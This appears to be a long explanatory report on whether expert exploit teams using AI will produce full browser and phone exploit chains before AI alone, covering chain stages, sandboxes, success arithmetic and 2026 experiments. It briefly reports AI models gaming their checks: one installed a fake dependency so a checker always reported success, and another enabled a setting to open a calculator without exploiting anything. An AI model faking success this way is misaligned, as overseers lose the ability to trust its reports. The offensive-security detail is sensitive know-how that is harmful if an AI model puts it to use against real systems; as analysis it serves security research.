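# Professional exploit developers using AI as a first route to full exploit chains

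## Full exploit chains and the teams that build them

An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw in software to gain access its makers never meant to give. Modern browsers and phones place several barriers between a web page and the rest of the device, so a single exploit rarely gives an attacker all the control they want. A full exploit chain, or full chain, is a set of linked exploits that crosses every security boundary between the attacker's entry point and that level of control. When someone opens a malicious page that uses a full chain, the attacker can read their messages, see their photos and listen through their microphone without warning. Spyware companies and intelligence services use full chains against their targets. Security researchers also build them so that software makers can fix the flaws.

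For years, only a small number of specialists could build full exploit chains. AI models can now do parts of this work, and in some cases perhaps nearly all of it. One prediction is that AI would first produce full chains by raising the output of existing browser and mobile exploit teams, before models did so alone or when used by people with no exploit skills. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as a full chain and what "first" means.

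### From a web page to the kernel

Phones isolate applications from one another. A game cannot read the messages in another app unless the user agrees, and spyware that asked for permission would reveal itself. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a study of the spyware trade by the company's threat analysts, gives this as the reason attackers have to break through the isolation instead. It reports that a chain often contains three or four zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. Remote code execution runs the attacker's code on the device, a sandbox escape frees that code from a confined environment, and local privilege escalation raises its rights to the maximum. Chrome now has an additional barrier partway through the first step, so an attack on Chrome on a phone has four stages.

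When a victim opens the malicious page, Chrome passes the page's JavaScript, the code that websites run on visitors' machines, to its JavaScript engine, V8. V8 runs inside a renderer, the process that turns a page into what the user sees. The attacker needs a flaw in V8 that lets the page's script corrupt memory. The V8 team reported that every Chrome exploit defenders caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of those flaws were in V8. The V8 flaws tend to be subtle logic errors. V8 compiles JavaScript into machine code while the page runs and, for speed, leaves out safety checks that its analysis finds redundant. If the analysis is wrong, the machine code can write past the end of an object. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not fix this, because the flaw is in the machine code that V8 generates.

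The stage has to give the attacker a primitive, because a crash alone is of little use. A primitive is a reliable, reusable ability gained from a flaw, such as reading or writing memory that should be out of reach. Here it is the ability to read and write V8's heap, which holds the page's JavaScript objects.

The next stage is to escape the engine sandbox, which in Chrome is the V8 heap sandbox. Without it, an attacker who controls the heap can change the memory addresses stored there to reach the rest of the renderer. V8's developers replaced those addresses with offsets from the start of a reserved region, or with entries in a protected table, so a corrupted object can now lead only to other places inside the region or to what the table allows. They assume that the attacker can already read and change anything inside the region. In their current documentation, they compare the design to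 the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel in an operating system. An attacker needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. This stage must let them read and write memory throughout the renderer, which they can then use to run their own code in it.

That code now runs on the victim's machine, but in a process with almost no privileges. *Sandbox*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, describes how the process sandbox works on Windows. The operating system denies the renderer access to nearly every file and resource. The renderer must request anything else it needs from the browser process, which has more privileges and checks requests against a policy. The designers treat any code in a renderer as malicious almost from the moment the process starts. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar arrangement in Firefox.

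To escape, the attacker must get code running in a more privileged process. The flaw that allows this may be in the browser process itself or in a part of the operating system that the renderer can still reach. Chromium's designers acknowledge that such operating system bugs can defeat their sandbox. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found that the browser sandbox escapes discovered that year all went through the operating system or the hardware.

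The last boundary is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs separate from one another. An exploit at this stage has to gain full privileges, known as root, which phone spyware needs to install itself and read every application's data.

### Two sandboxes, and what makes a chain full

A report of a "sandbox escape in Chrome" could mean an escape from either the engine sandbox or the process sandbox. The engine sandbox is a software barrier inside the renderer that confines corrupted memory. The process sandbox surrounds the whole renderer, confines running code, and relies on the operating system to enforce it. An attacker who has escaped the engine sandbox is therefore still inside the process sandbox. In *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a conference talk from Google's V8 security group, Groß (2024) shows the two escapes as separate steps, with a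 further "Chrome sandbox bug" between running code in the renderer and running it outside the process sandbox.

A 2026 experiment by the security company Hacktron shows how loosely the term "full chain" can be used. Its researcher had Anthropic's Claude Opus model build what the write-up calls a "full V8 exploit chain" against Discord, a chat application that includes its own copy of Chrome. The chain used n-days, which are flaws already disclosed or patched. They still worked because Discord's copy of Chrome was nine major versions out of date. The chain compromised the engine and escaped the engine sandbox. This was enough to run a program on the computer because Discord's main window had no process sandbox. Hacktron says an application with that sandbox enabled would have required a third exploit. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the code. Against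 an up-to-date Chrome, the same type of two-step exploit would leave the attacker confined to the renderer.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an exploit chain that an unreleased model built against stock Chrome on Mac. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists its four flaws in order. The first corrupted memory in V8, and the second let the exploit escape the engine sandbox and take over the renderer. The third, a race condition, revealed the browser process's memory layout, which the exploit used with the fourth flaw to run code outside the process sandbox. The race condition crossed no barrier by itself, which is one reason the number of flaws in a chain need not match the number of barriers.

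The published account has no kernel stage, so whether the chain is full depends on what the attacker wants. The chain is enough to run programs on a Mac with the user's own rights, but not to plant spyware with root privileges. Buyers of phone exploits usually want the kernel stage too. *Edge Under Siege*, a study by the security company TrendAI, reproduces exploit price lists, among them an entry from the broker Crowdfense for a mobile Chrome full chain at two to three million dollars. The entry lists all three of Google's exploit types, including privilege escalation. Charrier and colleagues note, however, that some attackers used fewer flaws, or only one, because they wanted only the access that a single application had.

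### How a team divides the work

Companies that sell exploits seldom publish how they staff a project, but the tasks follow from what a chain has to do. Someone has to choose the target product and the versions and devices that matter to the customer. Hacktron's researcher chose Discord because it had no process sandbox, so the chain needed one less step. Bug finders then look for flaws by reading source code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. For an n-day, they can start from the maker's patch, which shows where the flaw was.

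Most flaws that developers find never lead to a working exploit, and it takes skill to decide early which ones deserve weeks of effort. In Hacktron's project, the model went through 27 failed approaches over 22 sessions before one worked. The researcher knew how to exploit one of the flaws that the model had failed to exploit.

Then an exploit developer builds the primitives. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests AI models on 41 known V8 flaws, divides this work into ordered stages. The developer reaches the faulty code, triggers the fault, gains control of memory inside the engine sandbox, extends that control to the whole process and runs code. Lee and Brumley argue that human experts need different skills to produce a crash than to produce a dependable primitive, and that earlier tests of AI did not clearly distinguish the two. The stages do not include escaping the process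 sandbox, so a developer who completed them all would still have a good part of a full chain left to build.

Exploit developers face mitigations at every stage. These are protections that leave a flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. One of the most common puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so a developer who can write to memory still does not know where to write and may need another flaw that reveals an address.

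The exploits also have to fit together. A kernel exploit must start from the process the sandbox escape reached and use only the system functions available to that process. Each stage must also leave the device stable enough for the next. Browser and kernel specialists are often different people, so they must agree on how one stage hands over to the next.

Developers then test the chain. Customers want it to work on phones the developers have never touched, and a crash can alert the victim or leave traces that help defenders find the flaw. Lee and Brumley's test included a small version of this requirement. Its grading program runs each primitive several times with memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses fails.

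The team's work continues after it delivers a chain, because a software update can break the whole chain by fixing one of the flaws or just by moving something an exploit depended on. The spyware group Intellexa therefore offered a maintenance plan with its Nova surveillance system, as Google found in a leaked proposal. When software makers add a new boundary, repairing the chain can be a large project, since the team may have to find and exploit an additional flaw to get across it.

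The best-documented employers of such people are commercial surveillance vendors, which sell governments spyware and the exploits that install it. Google was tracking about 40 of them in early 2024. Many have exploit developers on staff and buy other exploits from independent researchers or from exploit brokers, companies that resell researchers' work, mostly to governments. Some acquire whole teams, as the Spanish vendor Variston did when it bought the Italian research firm Truel IT in 2018. State espionage groups also develop exploits, though Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to those groups in 2025, for the first time in Google's records. Exploit developers can also work on defence. Google's Project Zero studies zero-days to get rid of them, and independent researchers can report flaws for a reward instead of selling them.

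### Three routes to a chain

How much people contribute to an exploit chain built with AI varies widely. On the assisted route, experienced exploit developers direct the model or work alongside it, and supply technical judgment where the model lacks it. On the novice route, people without exploit skills rely on AI for the chain. They can contribute a goal, money and persistence, but they cannot tell a promising flaw from a hopeless one. On the autonomous route, a model produces the chain with no human help after the initial request. These routes are points on a scale, and real projects fall between them.

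Hacktron's chain is a good example of the assisted route. Its researcher spent about 20 hours on it, never touched the debugging software and described the role as "purely operational", but made two decisions that drew on years of exploiting applications like Discord, experience a novice wouldn't have. When the model kept picking bad candidates, the researcher pointed it at a flaw that looked workable, and later chose the known weakness for escaping the engine sandbox.

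Anthropic's Chrome chain is much closer to the autonomous end, though it is hard to say how close. Anthropic describes "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" but, as The Hacker News points out, does not break down what a person did at each step. Those details matter because a little help at the right moment can determine whether a chain works.

The prediction about expert teams is only that they will produce full exploit chains with AI before a model does so alone. It does not depend on whether experts are still needed afterwards. If teams were first by some months, the prediction would be correct even if models then made them redundant.

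"First" has more than one meaning here, and the answer may depend on which is used. It can mean the first route that anyone demonstrated. Evidence for this is the easiest to find, but it favours those who publish. An AI company has reasons to announce what its model can do, while a surveillance vendor that used AI to finish an exploit chain would want to keep that secret.

A "first route" can also mean the first whose chains somebody sold or used in an attack. Anthropic's demonstrations do not count, because the company built them in a laboratory and reported the flaws to the software makers. Evidence has to come from the market or from attacks that defenders catch, which are an unknown share of the total. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and cautioned that their figures cover only detected and disclosed flaws. They also count a flaw only if attackers used it before a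 patch was available, so their figures leave out finished chains that brokers hold in reserve. Even a captured exploit may not show whether AI helped to write it.

In the strictest sense, the "first route" is the first to raise the number of exploit chains in existence above what it would have been without AI. A team that used AI to build its usual two chains a year with half the staff would change its costs but not the number of chains. Finding flaws can even lower that number if the flaws are then fixed. Anthropic says it reported 62 Chrome flaws that Google has since fixed, including 13 sandbox escapes, and any of the 62 may have been part of a chain that someone already had.

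Counts of flaws also do not show how many chains exist. The mobile zero-days in Google's records rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise to chains with three or more flaws each, and part to researchers recovering whole chains where they had previously found only fragments. Browser flaws fell to under a tenth of the total in the same year. Charrier and colleagues attribute this to better browser security, but they also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding. If so, the number of working browser chains may not have fallen.

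## Why an expert with AI might succeed before AI alone

An exploit chain that fails at its last stage doesn't get the attacker past the final security boundary, however good the earlier stages were. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. David Autor applied the theory to automation in a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes. Autor wrote that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

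An expert using AI might build a full exploit chain before AI can do so alone. If a model can do most of the chain but is poor at one stage, it gives the most help to people who can do that stage themselves.

### The weakest stage

Take the four stages that lead from a web page to control of a phone. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of their separate chances:

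P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose, for illustration, that a model working alone succeeds at the four stages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. It completes the chain 3.6% of the time. If an expert takes over the last stage and raises its probability to 0.7, the success rate for the whole chain rises to 25.2%, seven times as high. If the expert instead made the first stage certain to succeed, the rate would rise only to 4%.

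| Who does the work | Engine flaw | Engine sandbox | Process sandbox | Kernel | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| Model, with an expert on the kernel stage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 25.2% |
| Expert alone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 24.0% |
| Whoever is better at each stage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 35.3% |
| Stronger model alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.6% |

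The expert's help is worth more when the model is good at everything else. If a weaker model managed only 0.3 at each of the first three stages, the same help on the kernel would add less than two percentage points to the chance of a full chain, instead of more than twenty. Better AI can therefore make a kernel specialist more useful, at least for a while. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar result for jobs in general. They find that pay can rise under partial automation because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. People also move their time to those tasks, so an expert could use the weeks once spent on the engine stage to work on the kernel. Gans and Goldfarb warn against judging a job by the average share of it that machines can do. The model in the example averages 0.575 per stage but almost never completes the full chain.

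The table also shows a weakness in the argument. An expert with a 0.7 chance of success at every stage completes 24% of chains without AI, hardly less than with the model's help on three stages. To do clearly better than either could alone, the team has to give each stage to whichever is better at it. Even then, the completion rate rises only from 24% to 35%, which would not transform an exploit company. For a team that could already build chains, the larger benefit is probably the time saved.

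### Labour saved and labour left

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the labour that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of the labour ten times faster, a project of 100 working days takes 28 days, with 20 for the work AI doesn't speed up and 8 for the rest. The team finishes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI-assisted work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup could not exceed five times.

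A tenfold gain on single tasks is plausible. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a model that the company released to selected organisations in April 2026. It reports that the model took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers, who break into systems to test their security, said would have taken weeks.

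The remaining 20 days of work are routine for an experienced team, but a novice might never finish that work because they lack the skills it requires. This is a better reason than the probabilities to expect output to rise first among existing teams. A team that builds two chains a year could build seven with the same staff if it can find enough flaws and customers.

The formula leaves out the work that AI creates. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a system that the French security company Quarkslab built to find flaws and turn them into exploits. Its agents explore the code, propose attacks and test their own candidates before a researcher looks at them. Quarkslab chose this design because researchers' attention is scarce and plausible false leads use it up. Lair gives the example of the data-transfer program curl, where the share of reported flaws that proved real fell from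 above 15% to below 5% as machine-written reports arrived. Volunteers spent hours on each bad report. If checking the AI's output adds ten days to the 28 above, the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

### When no stage is weak

The same multiplication means experts add less once models improve. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the four stages completes 66% of chains alone. An expert who made the last stage perfect would add only seven points, and one who took over that stage and succeeded 70% of the time would lower the total to 51%. The change can also come quickly, because small gains at every stage multiply across the chain. A model completes 6% of chains at 50% success per stage, 24% at 70%, and 66% at 90%.

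*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also derives non-linear gains from improvements in AI. It shows that people may not even keep the steps they are better at, because when AI already does the steps on either side, it can be more efficient to let it do the one in between. This seems likely in exploit work. An expert who takes over the process sandbox stage must first understand the primitives the model built, then hand back the result in a form the model can use. Letting the model try the whole chain may be more efficient. The paper found evidence in existing jobs that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, but this evidence does not directly cover exploit teams.

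In 2026, measured success at some stages rose sharply within months. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts in an experiment by Carlini and colleagues. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, agreed that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

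*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could trigger the V8 flaws that Lee and Brumley use as a test, but that none before Opus 4.6 made progress from there towards a primitive. Mythos Preview largely overcame this obstacle. It was the only model that reliably escaped the engine sandbox, which it did for more than half of the 41 flaws. After escaping, it usually got further, and it ran its own code for 21 of the flaws.

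The period in which AI needs human help to succeed can therefore be short. Carlini and colleagues mention a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, that a research company had exploited with Opus 4.6, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw after a single request. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because several protections that would normally hinder an attack did not apply.

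Browser chains were harder in April. For several browsers the model found the read and write primitives by itself, and Carlini and colleagues then "worked with" it to make the results more serious. In one case they added a process sandbox escape and a kernel exploit, so that opening a web page let the attacker write to the kernel. The weakest-link argument predicts this division of labour, with people joining in at the later stages. Anthropic says that by October it had a chain that escaped Chrome's process sandbox, built with little human help, so that stage may have needed experts for only about half a year.

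The kernel stage is less clear. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, some by linking three or four flaws, so 0.1 may already be too low for a kernel attack that starts from a normal account. A phone chain, however, starts from a much more confined process. None of the five October chains listed by The Hacker News takes over a phone from a web page. The Android chain requires the attacker to have the phone in hand, and the Safari chain reads data from other websites without taking control of the device.

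### Repeated tries

An expert's help also matters less if the model can try again. At 3.6% per attempt, eight independent attempts give about a 25% chance of at least one success, the same as one attempt with the expert's help, and 50 give about 84%. If a program can check each stage separately, the model can retry only the stage that failed. It would then need about 14 single-stage attempts, on average, to finish the example chain, compared with about 83 if every failure sent it back to the beginning.

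This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't, because the same model may make the same mistake every time. Suppose the model cannot break half of the targets and has a 7.2% chance per attempt on the rest, for an average of 3.6%. Fifty attempts on a randomly chosen target then give a 49% chance of at least one success, and further attempts add almost nothing.

Anthropic's work on the Linux kernel looks like a case of this. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans of the code it had not exploited any of them remotely. If each scan had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, three thousand scans would have had a 95% chance of at least one success. The comparison is rough, since a scan mostly looks for flaws and is not a full attempt at an exploit. By October, however, a newer, better Anthropic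 model had produced an exploit that ran commands with full privileges on Linux servers over the network, without a login, as long as the server accepted a certain type of connection.

A person can also end sessions in which a model keeps repeating its failures, as Hacktron's researcher did. Such help gets more out of the money spent on attempts, and it takes less skill than building a kernel exploit.

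The stages also depend on one another. A strong primitive early in the chain makes the later stages easier, so the true chance of success can be higher than the product. It can also be lower, because a kernel exploit that works by itself may fail from inside the process that the chain has reached. Someone has to plan for these dependencies when choosing the flaws, and the formula doesn't account for that choice.

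### Exploits as a matter of tokens

The security researcher Sean Heelan made the case for repeated tries in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* in January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. He expects that a state or group's ability to develop exploits will soon depend on how many tokens it can process over time, rather than on how many hackers it employs. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge for them by the million.

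Heelan names two conditions for a task to become industrial in this sense. An AI agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, in a working environment with suitable tools. It must also be able to check its answers quickly and accurately without human help. Exploit development fits both conditions. An exploit gives the attacker an ability that the program should not allow, so a script can run the exploit and test for that ability.

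Heelan tested this with a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had found the flaw. Heelan then gave a report of it to agents running on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked for exploits under six combinations of protections and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two. Most took less than an hour, and the usual limit of 30 million tokens per run cost about $30 with Opus.

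In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file from a version of QuickJS with all its file-handling functions removed. Several mitigations were active, and a sandbox prevented the agent from starting other programs. GPT-5.2 solved it in a little over three hours, using 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the others Heelan ran in parallel. *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical account of the experiments, says Opus 4.5 never attempted this scenario, so only one of the two scenarios it left unsolved was a failure. Heelan ran each model ten times in most scenarios and considers that too few runs to rank the two models.

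QuickJS has about 74,000 lines of code. Heelan estimates that the engines in Chrome and Firefox are ten times as large and at least ten times as complex, and says nobody can be sure that models will handle them until someone spends the tokens to try. The agents got past protections by using known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do, and found no new general way to defeat a protection. The experiments also covered only part of what a browser chain needs. QuickJS was not inside a browser, and in the scenario with a sandbox the agent could reach its goal without escaping the sandbox.

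The checking was not foolproof either. For one task, Heelan's checker used a copy of Opus to judge whether an exploit broke a rule about fixed addresses. GPT-5.2 tried to get around the check by installing a fake version of software the checker relied on that always reported success. If a model can fool the checker, more attempts also mean more false successes.

The agents received no advice on exploitation, but Heelan's experience went into the setup. Heelan built the environment, simplified a tool that Opus kept misusing, wrote the checkers and looked for ways the models might cheat. No one helped during the runs, so they were autonomous in the usual sense, but an expert had made them possible. Heelan then published the code for others to run. If most exploit work goes this way, an expert will need to build the setup only once, and other teams can reuse it.

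Heelan is less sure about tasks in which a wrong move ends the search. An agent can fail a thousand times against its own copy of a program, but an intruder in a live network may get only one chance before the defenders notice. Building a chain mostly allows for repeated failure, but using one mostly doesn't. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to deploy an exploit only once, which is why stability matters so much for exploits that people buy and sell. A developer with enough copies of the target can test for stability in advance. For at least one flaw, in V8, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the public ones had depended on luck.

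### Tedium and hard barriers

Many mitigations work by making exploitation slow and laborious. Others stop an exploit until its developer finds another flaw. Carlini and colleagues call the first kind friction and the second hard barriers, and they expect friction to lose much of its value. A model running at scale gets through tedious steps quickly and does not abandon a plan for being laborious. Their examples of hard barriers are the random placement of the kernel in memory and the rule that memory a program can write to cannot also be run as code. These barriers are only relatively hard, since Mythos Preview got past the first by also exploiting a flaw that revealed where the kernel was.

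Friction adds working time, so it belongs in the speedup formula. A protection that used to take a team 20 days takes two if AI does the work ten times faster. A hard barrier multiplies the chance of a full chain by the chance of getting past it, so a barrier that developers get past in half of their attempts halves that chance, however fast they work. Both of Chrome's sandboxes are hard barriers.

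Experienced teams should gain the most from reduced friction because they often know what they would do if they had the time. For example, Lee and another exploit author had privately discussed the plan behind the V8 exploit that worked almost every time, but had dismissed it as too complex. The model came up with the same plan without any public description of the technique and carried it out. A team with similar abandoned plans could now go back to them.

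*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an essay from April 2026, goes further and calls tedious mitigations useless against AI agents, because an agent can keep improving an exploit on its own until it has a full chain. The Linux results from the same month suggest this claim is too strong. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered protections with stopping Mythos Preview's remote attacks, and a layer that only adds work may still help alongside several others.

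### What teams have besides skill

A team that already has part of a chain does not need the model to succeed at every stage. For example, a team with a reliable process sandbox escape and a reliable kernel exploit needs only the two engine stages. With the model from the first example, its chance of a full chain is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, before any expert does new work. A newcomer with the same model but no stored exploits has a 3.6% chance. Stored exploits also help when an update breaks one stage of a working chain, because the team has to replace only that stage. They may be a better reason than skill to expect existing teams to succeed first, although teams lose stored exploits as software makers fix the flaws they rely on.

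Private techniques are probably less of an advantage than they were. The V8 case shows that a model can find an idea that specialists had kept private. Heelan had never seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest QuickJS task published either, but suspects that some professionals know it. In both cases the model could read the source code and test its ideas freely. Private knowledge may stay useful longer for phone components with closed code and hardware.

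Test devices help meet Heelan's two conditions. An agent can run as many copies of QuickJS as its owner will pay for, but a phone chain has to work with particular chips and software versions, and a failed kernel exploit can crash the phone. A company with many phones, and software that restarts them and records the results, can give an agent somewhere to search and a way to check what it finds. Others can buy the same equipment, but setting it up takes time and some knowledge of what to record.

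Established sellers also have customers, while a novice with a working chain would have to find a government or broker willing to trust a stranger. This advantage matters only if "first" means the first chain sold, rather than the first demonstrated. High prices reduce the expert's advantage, however. Buyers offer millions of dollars for a mobile Chrome chain, so an investor with no exploit developers can justify paying for many failed runs, just as an established seller can.

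Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, argues from experience at the security consultancy TrustedSec that models like Mythos speed up existing offensive work. They help researchers sort flaws and reach a usable exploit sooner, but human skill and each target's constraints still matter. Elze was writing mainly about attacks on ordinary organisations in April 2026, before Anthropic announced its Chrome chain. The essay is therefore better evidence of how practitioners used models at the time than of how long practitioners would be needed.

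### Restricted models and refusals

The teams with the most expertise do not necessarily have the best models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software before others had a similar model. In October 2026 it merged its restricted security programmes into three levels of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A browser maker's security team can expect to qualify, but a spyware company would probably have to hide what it does.

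Publicly available models may refuse to help. *The AIpocalypse* notes that some leading models hold back when asked to turn a crash into an exploit. AI companies also monitor for misuse, and according to the trade publication SC Media, Anthropic has said that blocking suspicious traffic as it happens "will create friction for legitimate research". An independent researcher may therefore have the skill to finish an exploit chain but lack permission to use the model that would speed up the work.

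Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines, avoid both obstacles but are less capable. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) describes finding a Windows zero-day in 76 minutes with leading commercial models and some human help, then repeating the hunt with open-weight models. One of them, GLM, found the flaw unaided, and most of the others needed some guidance. McIntosh writes that local models "need a bit more help, but a lot less convincing". Because McIntosh already knew the answer when giving that guidance, a team hunting for an unknown flaw would have a harder time. Still, an expert can make up for a weaker model in a way that a novice can't.

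Restrictions could therefore keep companies that sell exploits relying on experts assisted by AI, even after a model inside an AI laboratory no longer needs experts. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank's policy analysis, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. At the time of Anthropic's October chain, a team limited to models seven months behind would have had roughly what was available in March, when Opus 4.6 almost never completed an exploit alone. The delay may not last long, since Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months.

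## Exploit projects in which experts and models worked together

During 2026, several groups of experienced security researchers built browser or kernel exploits with AI and published accounts of who did what. The fullest come from Hacktron, from the security company Calif, and from XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing. Anthropic published much less about the exploit chain it built that spring, but that chain was the only one of these exploits that started at a web page and ended in the kernel.

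### Anthropic's chain from a web page to the kernel

For the exploit chain from April 2026, Mythos Preview built the browser primitives "fully autonomously", and Carlini and colleagues then "worked with" it on the sandbox escape and the kernel stage. The same kind of collaboration also produced a web page that could read another website's data, such as that of the visitor's bank.

In other places Anthropic describes the model's browser work without mentioning any help.

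| Passage | Wording | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, April | Mythos Preview "wrote a web browser exploit that chained together four vulnerabilities" and escaped two sandboxes | The model |
| Section on browsers, April | "we then worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity" | The model for the primitives, both for the rest |
| Section on patched flaws, April | The model could "autonomously write" sophisticated exploits, including one that escaped a browser sandbox | The model alone |
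| Follow-up by Cheng and colleagues, May | The model could combine primitives into "complete end-to-end attack chains" | The model |

These passages may not all be about the same exploit. The introduction mentions four flaws but no kernel stage, while the section on browsers mentions a kernel stage but doesn't give the number of flaws. If the passages do describe the same exploit, "autonomously" might include code that the model wrote by itself after researchers had told it what to attempt next. In the introduction, Carlini and colleagues use that word for the Linux and FreeBSD exploits but not for the browser exploit, which they describe in the sentence before. The section on browsers is probably the best guide, because it is the only passage that describes the work step by step.

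"Worked with" doesn't make clear who did what. The researchers may have developed the sandbox escape themselves, which would have taken weeks of specialist work. They may instead have told the model to look for one, or attached a kernel exploit that the model had already built unaided. They were capable of developing the escape themselves, since they mention their team's "extensive experience with memory corruption exploitation".

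Anthropic doesn't name the browser or the operating system, and it gives no time or cost for the chain. The closest figures are for a Linux exploit that the model built alone, in under a day and for under $2,000, from flaws that had already been patched. The browser flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of two documents about the browser exploits. A fingerprint lets Anthropic prove later that it held a particular file in April, but Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the post that the file could have been empty.

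The April chain is an example of the assisted route, but it is weak evidence that the route depends on experts, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the experts supplied a missing stage or only a few sentences of instruction.

### Hacktron's two runs

Hacktron's work is easier to examine because the same person, its co-founder and chief technical officer Mohan Pedhapati, ran two similar projects three months apart and wrote about what went wrong. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* covers the April run against the outdated Chrome inside Discord. Over a week, the project used 2.3 billion tokens, nearly all with Claude Opus 4.6, and they cost $2,283. Adding $4,000 for the 20 hours Pedhapati spent guiding the model brings the post's total to $6,283, so his time cost more than the model even though the model wrote the exploit.

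Choosing a flaw from V8's security fix records used most of the tokens. One flaw was too hard for both Opus and Pedhapati. After Pedhapati made the final choice, Opus took a day to build a working primitive from the patch alone, with no public exploit to copy. The V8 sandbox escape relied on a technique that another researcher, Seunghyun Lee, had reported to Google, so the project also drew on human expertise from the public record.

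Pedhapati's "purely operational" role was more technical than the phrase suggests. Pedhapati set up an environment where the model could test its ideas, ran sessions in parallel and tracked what had already failed. When Opus guessed at memory layouts, Pedhapati repeatedly had to send it back to read the code or use the debugger. When it got stuck on something Pedhapati didn't know either, Pedhapati had to study that part of the problem from the beginning, find where the model had gone wrong and explain how to proceed. The post lists this among the most time-consuming parts of the project.

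At one point the model cheated by switching on a setting that lets a page start programs directly, then opening the calculator that way, without exploiting anything. Exploit developers traditionally open the calculator to prove that they can run a program of their choice, so someone who knew only that convention could have taken this for success. Partway through its technical explanation of the finished exploit, Claude questions whether its own test for the flaw gives the same answer in both cases, offers a confusing reply and carries on. The exploit worked, but expertise was needed here too, to know which parts of the explanation to trust.

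In an April post, Pedhapati expected the biggest gains to go to a "small, capable team", which could supervise several exploit projects at once and would get far more from Mythos Preview than an amateur could. Pedhapati also predicted that anyone with enough patience and access to a model would eventually be able to attack unpatched software.

The July run went much faster. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how Pedhapati gave the same task to xAI's Grok 4.5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at two settings, Medium and Ultra. The target was a recent version of Chrome, 149, on a Mac. As before, V8's developers had already fixed the flaws. Each model received V8's source code and a version of the engine to test against. The model had to find usable flaws in the history of security fixes, build the primitives, escape the engine sandbox and run a command.

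Sol Ultra finished in three days for $1,596.89, with what Pedhapati calls "limited nudges". The post doesn't list the nudges or give the hours spent on them, so they can't be compared with April's 20 hours. A main agent started 74 others and gave them large parts of the task, such as developing a complete way to read memory. These sub-agents did about 70% of the work, while the main agent planned, rejected bad results and combined the rest. Its working text grew too long 33 times and had to be replaced with a summary, which was about 93% shorter on average, but it never seriously lost track of the task. In April, long sessions had made Opus forget what it had tried.

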